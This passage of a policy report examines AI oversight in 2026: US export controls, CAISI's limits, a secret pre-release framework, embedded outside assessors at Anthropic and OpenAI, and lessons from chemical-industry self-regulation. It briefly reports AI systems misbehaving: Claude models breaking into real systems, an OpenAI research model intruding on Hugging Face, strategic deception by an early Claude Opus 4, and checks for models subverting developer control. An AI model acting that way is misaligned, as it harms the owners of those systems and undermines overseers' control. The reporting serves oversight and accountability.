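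The government's strongest action against a model, the June export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, apparently began with a warning from another company rather than a government test. According to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), the company had apparently told officials that foreign adversaries could exploit a loophole in the models' restrictions on finding software flaws. The agencies had not yet built the order's classified benchmark. The case shows that officials can act quickly on a private warning, but it is poor evidence for voluntary disclosure by developers, because the warning seems to have come from someone else.

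The Brennan Center also asks what would happen if the 30-day access period ended before officials finished testing, or while they and the company still disagreed about a fix. Under the order, the company could apparently release the model anyway, though it would risk further export controls.

### Staff and money

CAISI is small for the work it has to do. The United States has most of the leading AI companies but spends far less on its civilian testers than Britain does. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reports that CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK AISI's budget. Transformer had reported in July that the British institute had almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. If both comparisons start from the same $10 million, the British budget is about $60 million to $80 million.

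CAISI has also lost two directors. In April the White House removed the center's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would run the center in the meantime. CAISI still had no permanent head in November. Some people told the Associated Press that the center's new informal link to a White House office could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money.

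The agencies that built the classified benchmark have staffing problems. The Brennan Center, a critic of the administration, reported in June that CISA had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials. It also thought the Treasury lacked the expertise to lead a response to AI risks across the government. The NSA had mostly escaped the cuts, but it had lost its leaders the year before in what the Brennan Center calls a politically motivated purge. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that the officials in charge also disagreed. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross had not acted urgently enough. Cairncross's head of policy was planning to leave.

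Governments can get some of the expertise they need from outside partners. In October, Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests for AI models, published a benchmark called DualChem, developed in partnership with CAISI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as a way to help agencies judge the risks of using AI models in chemistry. Such partners can write and run tests, but officials still have to decide what a bad score means and who needs to know about it. Those decisions require people with security clearances and technical knowledge who are available during the few weeks when a warning is useful.

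### American tests before British ones

UK AISI has more money than CAISI, but most of the models it needs to test belong to American companies. On 22 September 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that Cairncross's office had asked both companies not to share the new models with UK AISI until American authorities had tested them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reports that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to UK AISI.

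The White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared their models with partners, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A senior official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". UK AISI tested Astra before its release on 3 September, so if the official was right, American testers must have had the model first.

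The security argument has some force before a release. A model that can find unknown flaws is dangerous in the wrong hands, and each organisation that holds a copy gives thieves another target. A government might also want to repair its own networks before anyone else learns what the model can find. But the argument was much weaker once the September models were on sale, because criminals could then use the public versions. Delay also leaves Americans less protected, because the repairs OpenAI made to GPT-5.6 after UK AISI's tests protected users everywhere.

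On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had dropped the request. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), Reuters' account in the Straits Times, describes this as a softer stance on international safety work. In December the institute tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its hacking safeguards disabled. Ordinary customers could not obtain that version, which suggests that OpenAI was cooperating again.

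No company had to break a contract for Britain to lose its early access, because the companies' agreements with the institute are not normally binding. The US government's request was also informal, but the companies had to choose between the two governments, and the US had imposed export controls on Anthropic three months before. Britain then regained its access without changing any law or improving its testing. The institute's skill evidently gives companies a reason to cooperate, but British officials cannot count on seeing a model before its release if another government can interrupt the arrangement with a request. A British law requiring access would make it harder for companies to refuse, but it would not resolve the conflict if American law forbade a company to hand the model over.

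### CAISI's unpublished evaluations

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, and the public has seen only a few. In late 2024, under its old name, it published tests it had run with the British institute on two new models, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. A 26 June letter from Senator Budd's office (2026) cites two later evaluations, published in September 2025 and May 2026, both of models from China's DeepSeek. At least four evaluations are therefore public, about a tenth of the total. NIST's figure of 40 has no breakdown, so the true share could be higher.

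DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so CAISI could test them without the company's help. Those two reports may have helped American customers avoid insecure software, but they contain nothing that an American company told the government in confidence. The 2024 reports did describe models that companies had shared before release, which shows that a government can publish something useful about such a model without revealing confidential details.

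In June 2026, Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments, according to Gizmodo. The month before, the Commerce Department had removed, without explanation, its web page about the testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, Transformer reported. Budd, a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, asking them to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He accepted that the NSA had an important role but argued that open findings help other researchers and the companies that build on their work. In August, members of Congress asked again about CAISI's silence.

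NIST had also kept test results to itself under President Biden. In October 2024, at a security conference in Virginia, it helped run a red-teaming exercise on several AI systems, including Meta's Llama. Over two days, participants found 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave, for example by leaking personal data. They also found parts of NIST's guidance on AI risk too vague to use. NIST never published the report on the exercise. WIRED revealed this in August 2025, and people involved told the magazine that officials had feared a clash with the incoming Trump administration. If they were right, officials can withhold a report for political reasons even when national security does not require it.

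### The secret framework

The voluntary framework of August 2026 is harder to examine than CAISI's work because the public has not seen even its rules. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at the White House briefing agreed to it and that it covers closed-source models with leading capabilities and national-security risks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google submitted joint edits to the draft, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider. The three companies with perhaps the most to gain or lose therefore helped write rules that smaller developers could not read. Some of those developers told Fortune they feared the framework would entrench closed models that appear to have the government's approval.

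Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, requested the text on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, and on 1 September it sued Cairncross's office, Kratsios's office, and the Commerce and Treasury Departments. Explaining the group's reasons in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) supports rigorous testing but objects that the executive branch is choosing which companies may release products, and which customers get them, without oversight from Congress. The group's proposed court order (Protect Democracy, 2026) would have required the agencies to finish searching by 15 September and to hand over whatever they could release by the end of the month.

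Kratsios's office soon released 132 pages, nearly all blacked out. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) learned little from them beyond the names of two officials who took part in the discussions. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the framework, the list of trusted partners, the legal authority for the scheme, and the terms on which companies join the clearinghouse. In the same month, more than two dozen groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, according to Semafor.

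On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that it did so despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the index the government had to supply, which describes each record and the grounds for withholding it.

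| Record | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July 2026 | 7 | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information; internal deliberations and advice |
| Draft executive order, 24 May 2026, covering the scheme's legal authority | 7 | Internal deliberations and advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

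The index lists no record of the clearinghouse's terms. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's grounds by early November, so those grounds remain the government's claims.

### What secrecy protects

The government told Protect Democracy that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". That is easy to believe for the tasks in the NSA's benchmark, because a foreign intelligence service could learn from them which kinds of attack the NSA considers most dangerous. Models might also learn the tasks in training, which would spoil the benchmark. The threshold deserves some protection too, because a company that knew it exactly might try to stop just below it.

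There is also a reasonable case for keeping the names of trusted partners secret. If a model is very good at hacking, a public list of the organisations with early access would show thieves where to look for it. The government says it compiled its list from customer lists that companies gave it in confidence. If it published the names, companies might share less next time.

These arguments don't extend easily to the framework. Executive Order 14409 provides for a classified benchmark, but Axios points out that the order does not designate the framework as classified. An attacker would gain little from knowing how long the government may keep a model, which agencies may use it, or what happens if testers and the company disagree. If a few sentences in the seven pages would reveal something dangerous, officials could black them out. But they say they cannot separate any part for release, and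 only a judge who reads the document can check whether that is true. The government does not claim that releasing the draft order on legal authority would create a security risk.

Critics think the secrecy does harm beyond making decisions hard to contest, an objection Tech Policy Press shares. Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead counsel in the case, told Marcus that rules known only to a few powerful people are "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse" and for avoidable mistakes. She offered no evidence that officials had favoured a company, but a rival that lost early customers because of such favouritism would have trouble proving it.

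Secrecy can also make a warning less useful. Suppose government testers discover that a model is unusually good at breaking into the control systems of water plants. A large utility on the partner list could prepare, but a small utility not on the list might not hear of the danger until the model is released. Officials could warn every plant to strengthen a particular kind of equipment without naming the model or describing the attack. The public cannot find out whether the framework allows or requires such warnings.

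### The NSA as author and judge

Publishing the framework would not settle who checks the classified part. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the director of the NSA both set the standard for covered frontier models and decide which models meet it. It calls this "a concentration of authority with no outside validation". If the benchmark has a flaw, such as tasks that miss an important kind of attack, no outside expert is able to notice it.

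The order has the Treasury and CISA develop the benchmark with the NSA. But if the Brennan Center is right about CISA's losses and the Treasury's lack of expertise, the two agencies may not be able to challenge the NSA on technical questions.

The Federation wants the Department of Defense to use federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as outside assessors. These centres do long-term research for the government. They already have secure buildings and technical staff, and because their outside work is restricted, they don't depend on AI developers for money. Government officials would still make the final decision. The proposal follows the example of FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services, in which assessors examine a service and agencies decide whether to use it.

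This would be an improvement, since a second group of experts could find errors without anyone publishing the benchmark. But the centres would be more independent of the companies than of the government. The NSA is part of the Department of Defense, which would choose the assessors, and the NSA sponsors one of the centres the Federation suggests, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing. Assessors with that relationship might hesitate to tell the agency that its benchmark was poor. The Federation accepts that another review would also take time and money, and the 30-day limit leaves little time for one.

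The Federation proposes that NIST consult the NSA and CISA and then publish the criteria for choosing the partners. The criteria would describe what an organisation does, such as running critical infrastructure, so a utility could see whether it qualified and object if officials turned it down. The names of organisations already on the list could stay secret.

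## Do independent assessors make company testing more reliable?

The Federation's research centres would check a government agency's work. By late 2026 some AI companies were also letting outsiders check the companies' work, in a few cases from desks inside the company. These assessors have caught errors that an ordinary reader of a company's report could not have found. But each company chose its own assessors and agreed with them on the terms for publishing, and none of the announced terms appears to let an assessor stop a release.

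### What makes an assessor independent

A company that picks its assessor can choose a lenient one or decline to invite a harsh one back. This can influence even an honest assessor, who knows that future invitations depend on the company. Payment creates a similar pressure. In an experiment with pollution auditors in India, changing who chose and paid the auditors changed what they reported.

Some assessors refuse payment from AI companies. AVERI, a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI adviser Miles Brundage, audited Google DeepMind without pay. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI accepts no cash from frontier AI companies or their executives, though it does accept credits for using six companies' models. Unpaid audits would be hard to sustain across the industry, so Brundage has suggested that companies pay into a common fund. Assessors paid from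 that fund would have less reason to worry about displeasing any one company.

Assessors' access matters as much as money. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who see only the final version of a model, shortly before release, will miss the harm it can do earlier, when the company's staff are already using it. They also can't judge the company's monitoring or how it responds to problems. Apollo has a commercial interest in this argument because it hopes to do this kind of work, but the Hugging Face intrusion supports it, since most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

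An assessor also needs some control over its own report. Companies have good reason to remove a working jailbreak or a customer's data, and to ask for time to repair a fault before attackers read about it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that such a repair period is among the seven principles OpenAI wants assessors to follow. But a company that can remove or delay findings could also hide an embarrassing result, unless the assessor can at least tell the public that the company removed or delayed something.

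Finally, somebody has to act on the assessors' report. Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* lists its assessments of more than a dozen models, several of them unflattering. Apollo found that an early version of Claude Opus 4 engaged in strategic deception more than any frontier model it had studied before. In February 2026, Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. The list gives no reason, so the refusal may not reflect a fault in the model, but Anthropic released Opus 4.6 without Apollo's assessment.

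### METR's review of a risk report

The best-documented test of an outside reviewer also concerns Opus 4.6. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. The worry is that AI able to do research by itself could produce dangerous technology, including more powerful AI, faster than people could manage.

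Anthropic used AI research as an early warning for other sciences because it understands that field best. It reasoned that if Opus 4.6 could not easily replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the model was not close to automating research in general. Opus 4.6 had already reached the top scores on most of the company's tests of autonomous work, so those tests could no longer rule much out, and Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff.

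METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that this evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. The most important survey question asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 0.1%, so answering "unlikely" did not show that an employee thought the chance was very low.

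Five of the 16 respondents at first chose a higher answer. Anthropic asked those five what they meant, but did not contact the people whose answers implied low risk. Anthropic reported that the five had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed them hard, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. METR also thought the survey's wording might nudge staff towards low answers, since the heading above the key question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see".

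METR also found a gap in the argument. Showing that Opus 4.6 could not automate all of research did not rule out that AI could speed it up enormously. If models wrote the code, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the general direction, progress might still become dangerously fast.

Even so, METR agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on months of people using Opus 4.6 without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field. Anthropic's conclusion was probably right, but its method could easily give the wrong answer for a stronger model.

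Anthropic gave METR a good deal of information that the public did not see: an internal review of the report, some results from monitoring for faster AI research, the survey questions and details of the follow-up conversations. From an earlier review, METR also had answers to more than two dozen questions and five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version.

This access exposed an error that readers of the published report could not have found. Anthropic had written that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. In correspondence, METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic had counted the missing response as a negative one, as METR explained in the summary of its original review.

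On 27 April METR sent Anthropic two versions of its review. One assessed the report as it stood, and the other assumed Anthropic would correct it by disclosing the missing answer and adding the word "modest" where it described the software improvements. These small changes left the survey and the wider argument as they were, and METR reached the same overall verdict in both versions.

The review also came too late to affect the release, because METR started it on 6 March, a month after Opus 4.6 came out. Anthropic could have vetoed publication under what METR described as a pilot arrangement, but it did not, and it removed nothing. So METR was willing to criticise a company it depended on for access, and Anthropic was willing to let it publish the criticism, at least when both agreed that the danger was low.

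They had a more important disagreement in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's August report, METR accepted that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### Whether companies take the advice

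Outside advice can change a test more when it arrives before the release. METR (2025) provides rare figures from the outside review of OpenAI's gpt-oss tests. OpenAI carried out eight of the 17 recommendations, including five of the six that METR considered most urgent, and partly addressed the sixth.

The sixth recommendation was about clear criteria for when a model counts as high-risk. OpenAI did not show METR its thresholds, its reasons for them or the procedure it had used to set them in advance. METR could therefore improve the measurement but could not check how OpenAI would interpret the result. Most of the completed recommendations were about drawing out the model's full abilities.

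### Assessors inside the companies

In September 2026, after the summer's hacking incidents, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to what employees have. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. The companies then made different arrangements.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun work. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Sizov (2026), on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, reports that Anthropic gave up the right to veto METR's publications. Anthropic can still require redactions in categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data and details of how its models are built, but METR may say publicly whether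 it thinks a redaction was justified.

A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave) and Goodfire (a company that studies the models' internal workings). The table also includes METR's separate investigation of the four incidents in which Claude broke into real systems.

| Arrangement | What the assessor may see, and for how long | Limits on publication | Who gets the findings |
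|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools and staff, much as an employee would; end date unclear | No veto; redactions in agreed categories | The public |
| METR on the Claude incidents | Transcripts, and staff who may share confidential information; eight weeks, extendable | Unclear | No published report by early December |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training records and approved staff; four months | Redactions; what staff say needs confirmation | The public, in two reports |
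| METR at OpenAI | Model versions and records from one very large training run | Redactions | The public |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, their written reasoning and selected tests; six weeks | Redactions; nothing on internal-only models | The public, with a full version for a board committee |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models | Unclear | Mainly OpenAI's researchers |

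The companies chose the assessors in every case, and OpenAI must also approve the individual Transluce staff who work on its premises. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, although OpenAI covers computing, equipment and workspace. OpenAI's protocols include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest. In other industries, cooling-off periods limit how soon an auditor can go to work for a client. Anthropic says its evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate.

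In its first assessment at OpenAI, METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date. This stage of training rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. METR sets its own priorities within that run and can look for failures that OpenAI's tests missed. Apollo will examine four specific claims, including that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' control and that models have not tried to do so during internal use.

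Goodfire's role is harder to call independent. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models, though it also plans to publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks much like contract work. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it is a weak check on what OpenAI tells the public. Mowshowitz also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down, a sign that Goodfire values being a separate company.

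The restriction on what Transluce can publish may matter most. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its staff will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but may not publish results about such models. If they found another research model behaving like the one that broke into Hugging Face, the full account would go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the public would have to learn of it some other way.

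### Altman's promise of employee-like access

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the OpenAI agreements fall well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which would discourage anyone hoping to raise a concern quietly.

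Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside investigations of the Hugging Face attack, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. OpenAI had fired Korbak and two other safety employees, so he is not a neutral witness. But Transluce, which signed one of the agreements, also says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

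Transluce and OpenAI plan to arrange a broader assessment in early 2027. Until then, OpenAI will decide whether to grant each of Transluce's requests for more access, and Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals.

### The White House accord

Six companies have promised the US government that they will use outside assessors. On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, together with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Mascellino describes four layers of control that the companies agreed to set up:

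1. internal controls to monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including risks from hacking, biology and chemistry;
2. an internal team to check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess the controls;
4. an independent committee of the board to receive reports from all of these people and make sure that repairs happen.

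This design is sensible because the auditor's findings go to directors who can overrule the managers responsible for a launch. But the accord creates no new legal requirements and no penalty for companies that ignore it. Rugaber and colleagues reported that Trump suggested naming about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks credited the president with getting companies to accept responsibility for safety.

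The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House published dates agreed with the companies. Stan lists them.

| Deadline | What each company should do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Bring minimum standards for those controls into effect, and try to convene the independent board committee |

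A company could meet the auditing deadline just by signing a contract with an auditor, because the auditor has no deadline for finishing. The auditing deadline also falls a month before the one for minimum standards, so auditors may at first have little to measure the controls against.

Anthropic is already working with the outside assessors METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presents its four pilot agreements with outside assessors as fulfilling the accord. But the pilots focus on whether models behave as intended during training and internal use, while the accord's controls also cover biological and chemical threats.

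Google DeepMind, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX (which now owns xAI) also signed the accord, but they do not appear to have named auditors under it. AVERI has audited Google DeepMind, however, and Apollo tested Meta's Muse Spark model in May.

### A shortage of assessors and of methods

The same few organisations appear in almost all these arrangements. METR, for example, is reviewing Anthropic's risks, investigating the Claude incidents and assessing OpenAI's training. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff for the job. It has six people at a company whose records include hundreds of millions of transcripts, so it has to choose a small part of the work to examine.

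More organisations could join, including Accenture, which has far more employees than METR, and the research centres that the Federation of American Scientists proposed for checking the NSA's benchmark. But having more staff doesn't guarantee skill. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has stressed that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

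Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI risk, worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of auditing is premature. An accountant can check a company's accounts against established rules, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model would try to escape human control, and companies rarely make standardised claims about this that an outsider could prove or disprove. Cotra considers this problem more basic than a shortage of staff, and hiring more people would not solve it.

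Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific safety claims, and that assessors try to verify or falsify them and publish the results. Apollo plans to do this with its four claims at OpenAI. This doesn't solve the problem Cotra raised, because a claim such as "training did not encourage subversion" is still hard to test. But assessors can notice bad reasoning without a mature science. For example, METR needed no new method to see that a survey answer of "below 50%" could not establish a very low risk.

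### Dependence on the company's goodwill

Gyges's more serious objection is that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks, but a bank cannot remove its examiners. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

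These ties are a reason for caution, although METR's published criticisms are evidence that it doesn't simply approve what Anthropic does. Assessors' lack of authority is a harder objection to answer. OpenAI's signed agreement gave much less access than its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised, and no assessor could have forced him to keep his word.

The usual reply is that assessors can make a company's refusals public. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work as an essential part of its agreement with OpenAI. When assessors have this right, a company that cuts off access or removes a finding has to expect questions from customers, officials and its own staff. Publicity works only if those people pay attention and can respond, and it doesn't help an assessor the company never invites.

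Anthropic's terms improved during 2026, from a general veto in April to no veto in October. METR had said in April that it wanted to move in that direction. The change shows that an assessor can bargain for more independence without a law, but Anthropic can still offer worse terms when the agreement ends.

### Facts taken on trust

An assessor who sees only what the company selects can be misled, however careful the assessment. When METR reviewed the February report, it had to rely on Anthropic's summaries of what employees had said. The Claude incidents show that an honest company can also supply incomplete records. Anthropic's first search missed the fourth incident, and METR would have missed it too if it had worked only from the transcripts in that search.

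Anthropic found that incident while assembling records for METR, so the investigation improved the company's account before METR reported anything. Anthropic says METR can examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and take as long as it considers necessary. This wide access is the best answer to the objection because it lets investigators follow leads into records the company did not think to include.

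Readers still have to trust the assessor, sometimes without seeing much of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, not only the categories it had announced in October, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it was protecting confidential details that might help its competitors move faster.

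That is a respectable reason, since publishing a faster way to build powerful AI could increase the danger METR was studying. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But METR and Anthropic's researchers were both very unsure how to interpret the evidence as a whole, and much of what Anthropic removed had several plausible readings. Experts who haven't seen that evidence can't suggest a better reading of it, though a second assessor with the same access or a government body that received the complete report could.

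## Do voluntary schemes reduce harm without legal pressure?

In other industries, voluntary safety schemes have reduced harm mostly when outsiders could check the results and penalise companies for bad ones. Without such checks, companies that joined have often done no better than those that stayed out. Most of this evidence concerns factory pollution, which researchers can measure every year, so only part of it applies to AI. The laws on frontier AI are too new for anyone to know whether they reduce harm.

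### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

In the 1980s a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, favourable opinion of the American chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, and polls showed that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. The industry's main trade association responded in October 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt.

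The programme's codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. Companies had to keep reducing their waste, for example, but they chose their own targets, and using less office paper could count. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. A board member described the association's approach to slow members as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". It offered them help but had never expelled one for falling short.

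King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members of the programme with non-members using official pollution records from 3,606 chemical plants between 1987 and 1996. The plants belonged to about 1,500 companies, of which 130 were in the programme in 1990 and 160 by 1996. They weighted emissions of 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below their estimate of what was normal that year for a plant of its size and branch of the industry.

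Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join. After the programme began, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points and members' by about two points. Members also improved more slowly relative to similar plants, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company with its own past. They were therefore more confident that the programme had not helped its members than that it had made them worse.

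The chemical industry's total toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the same period, so without a comparison group, Responsible Care could easily have looked successful. Improvements at AI companies could be misread in the same way. UK AISI's experts took much longer to break the safeguards on newer models, but there is no comparable group of frontier companies that did no red teaming, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the testing.

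The study has weaknesses. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully than other companies, which would have made them look dirtier. Non-members may have improved partly because the programme drew attention to them, in which case comparing the two groups would understate the programme's benefit. King and Lenox also left out accidents, which are too rare to show much about a company's performance.

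King and Lenox blame the lack of penalties and outside checks, and contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an American industry body. Joseph Rees, a scholar of self-regulation, judged the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. It twice showed its assessments of members to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. But the nuclear industry had fewer companies than the chemical industry, and regulation limited competition between them, so the regulator's involvement may not fully explain the institute's success.

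Frontier AI has few leading companies, as nuclear power did, but they compete intensely. They also set most of their own safety thresholds, much as Responsible Care's members set their own targets. CAISI has no power comparable to the nuclear regulator's power to order a shutdown.

The chemical industry later changed its programme. In 2002, the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* quoted the industry as saying it had replaced the old codes and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification. King has since said, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that the more effective schemes discipline members through pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, check compliance impartially, and have a way to change their rules. King adds that a federal report credited the research with directly helping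 to improve Responsible Care. If so, outsiders with good data helped to change a voluntary scheme without a new law.

### Companies that report their own violations

Since 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has reduced fines for companies that report their own violations. It waives the punitive part of the fine if a company finds a violation through regular audits, reports it within 21 days, corrects it within 60 and takes steps to prevent another. The company may still have to pay back whatever it gained by breaking the rules.

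About 670 organisations had come forward by October 1999, which the EPA presented as a success. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) found that failures to file reports or keep records made up 91.5% of the violations these organisations reported, compared with 17.0% of those the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. The telephone company GTE, for example, reported 511 failures to notify the authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid. The fines the EPA first proposed, before any discount, also suggested that the self-reported violations were less serious.

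The contrast is weaker evidence against the policy than it looks. Three of the 137 self-reported cases accounted for 1,493 of the roughly 3,400 violations, so a few large companies strongly affected the percentages. The policy also excludes violations that caused or might cause serious harm, which gave companies less reason to report their worst ones. Still, the number of reports was a poor measure of what the policy achieved. A government that counts how many faults AI companies disclose could be misled in the same way.

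A company that reports minor violations may still be improving. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008) matched 688 plants that had reported themselves to the EPA with about 19,300 that had not. Matched plants were in the same industry and had the same record of inspections, violations and penalties in each of the two previous years. The study then compared the number of abnormal toxic releases, such as those from a ruptured tank, before and after the first group reported. Only some plants had to publish figures on these releases, so this comparison uses a smaller sample.

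Releases fell by 20% at the plants that had reported themselves, relative to the matched plants. That is about one fewer release every three years at plants that had previously averaged 1.7 a year. The fall was 23% at plants with no recent violations or penalties and 7% at those with a poor recent record, though the 7% fall could easily have been chance. The evidence that the two groups differed is suggestive but not conclusive.

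These plants reported their own violations under an existing law to an agency that inspected them. Toffel and Short note that plants were more likely to do so after regulators had watched them more closely. They also argue that a promise is informative only if it burdens the company making it, because otherwise a careless company could make the same one. Admitting a violation invites scrutiny, whereas signing a code of conduct demands little. They cite a review of voluntary environmental programmes in general, which found that participants did not improve more than non-participants.

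In a related 2010 study, Short and Toffel found that companies were more likely to keep their promises to police themselves if regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily, and if the companies had made those promises without an explicit threat of punishment. Companies with poor records were less likely to follow through. For AI, this favours steady inspection over occasional threats such as the June export controls.

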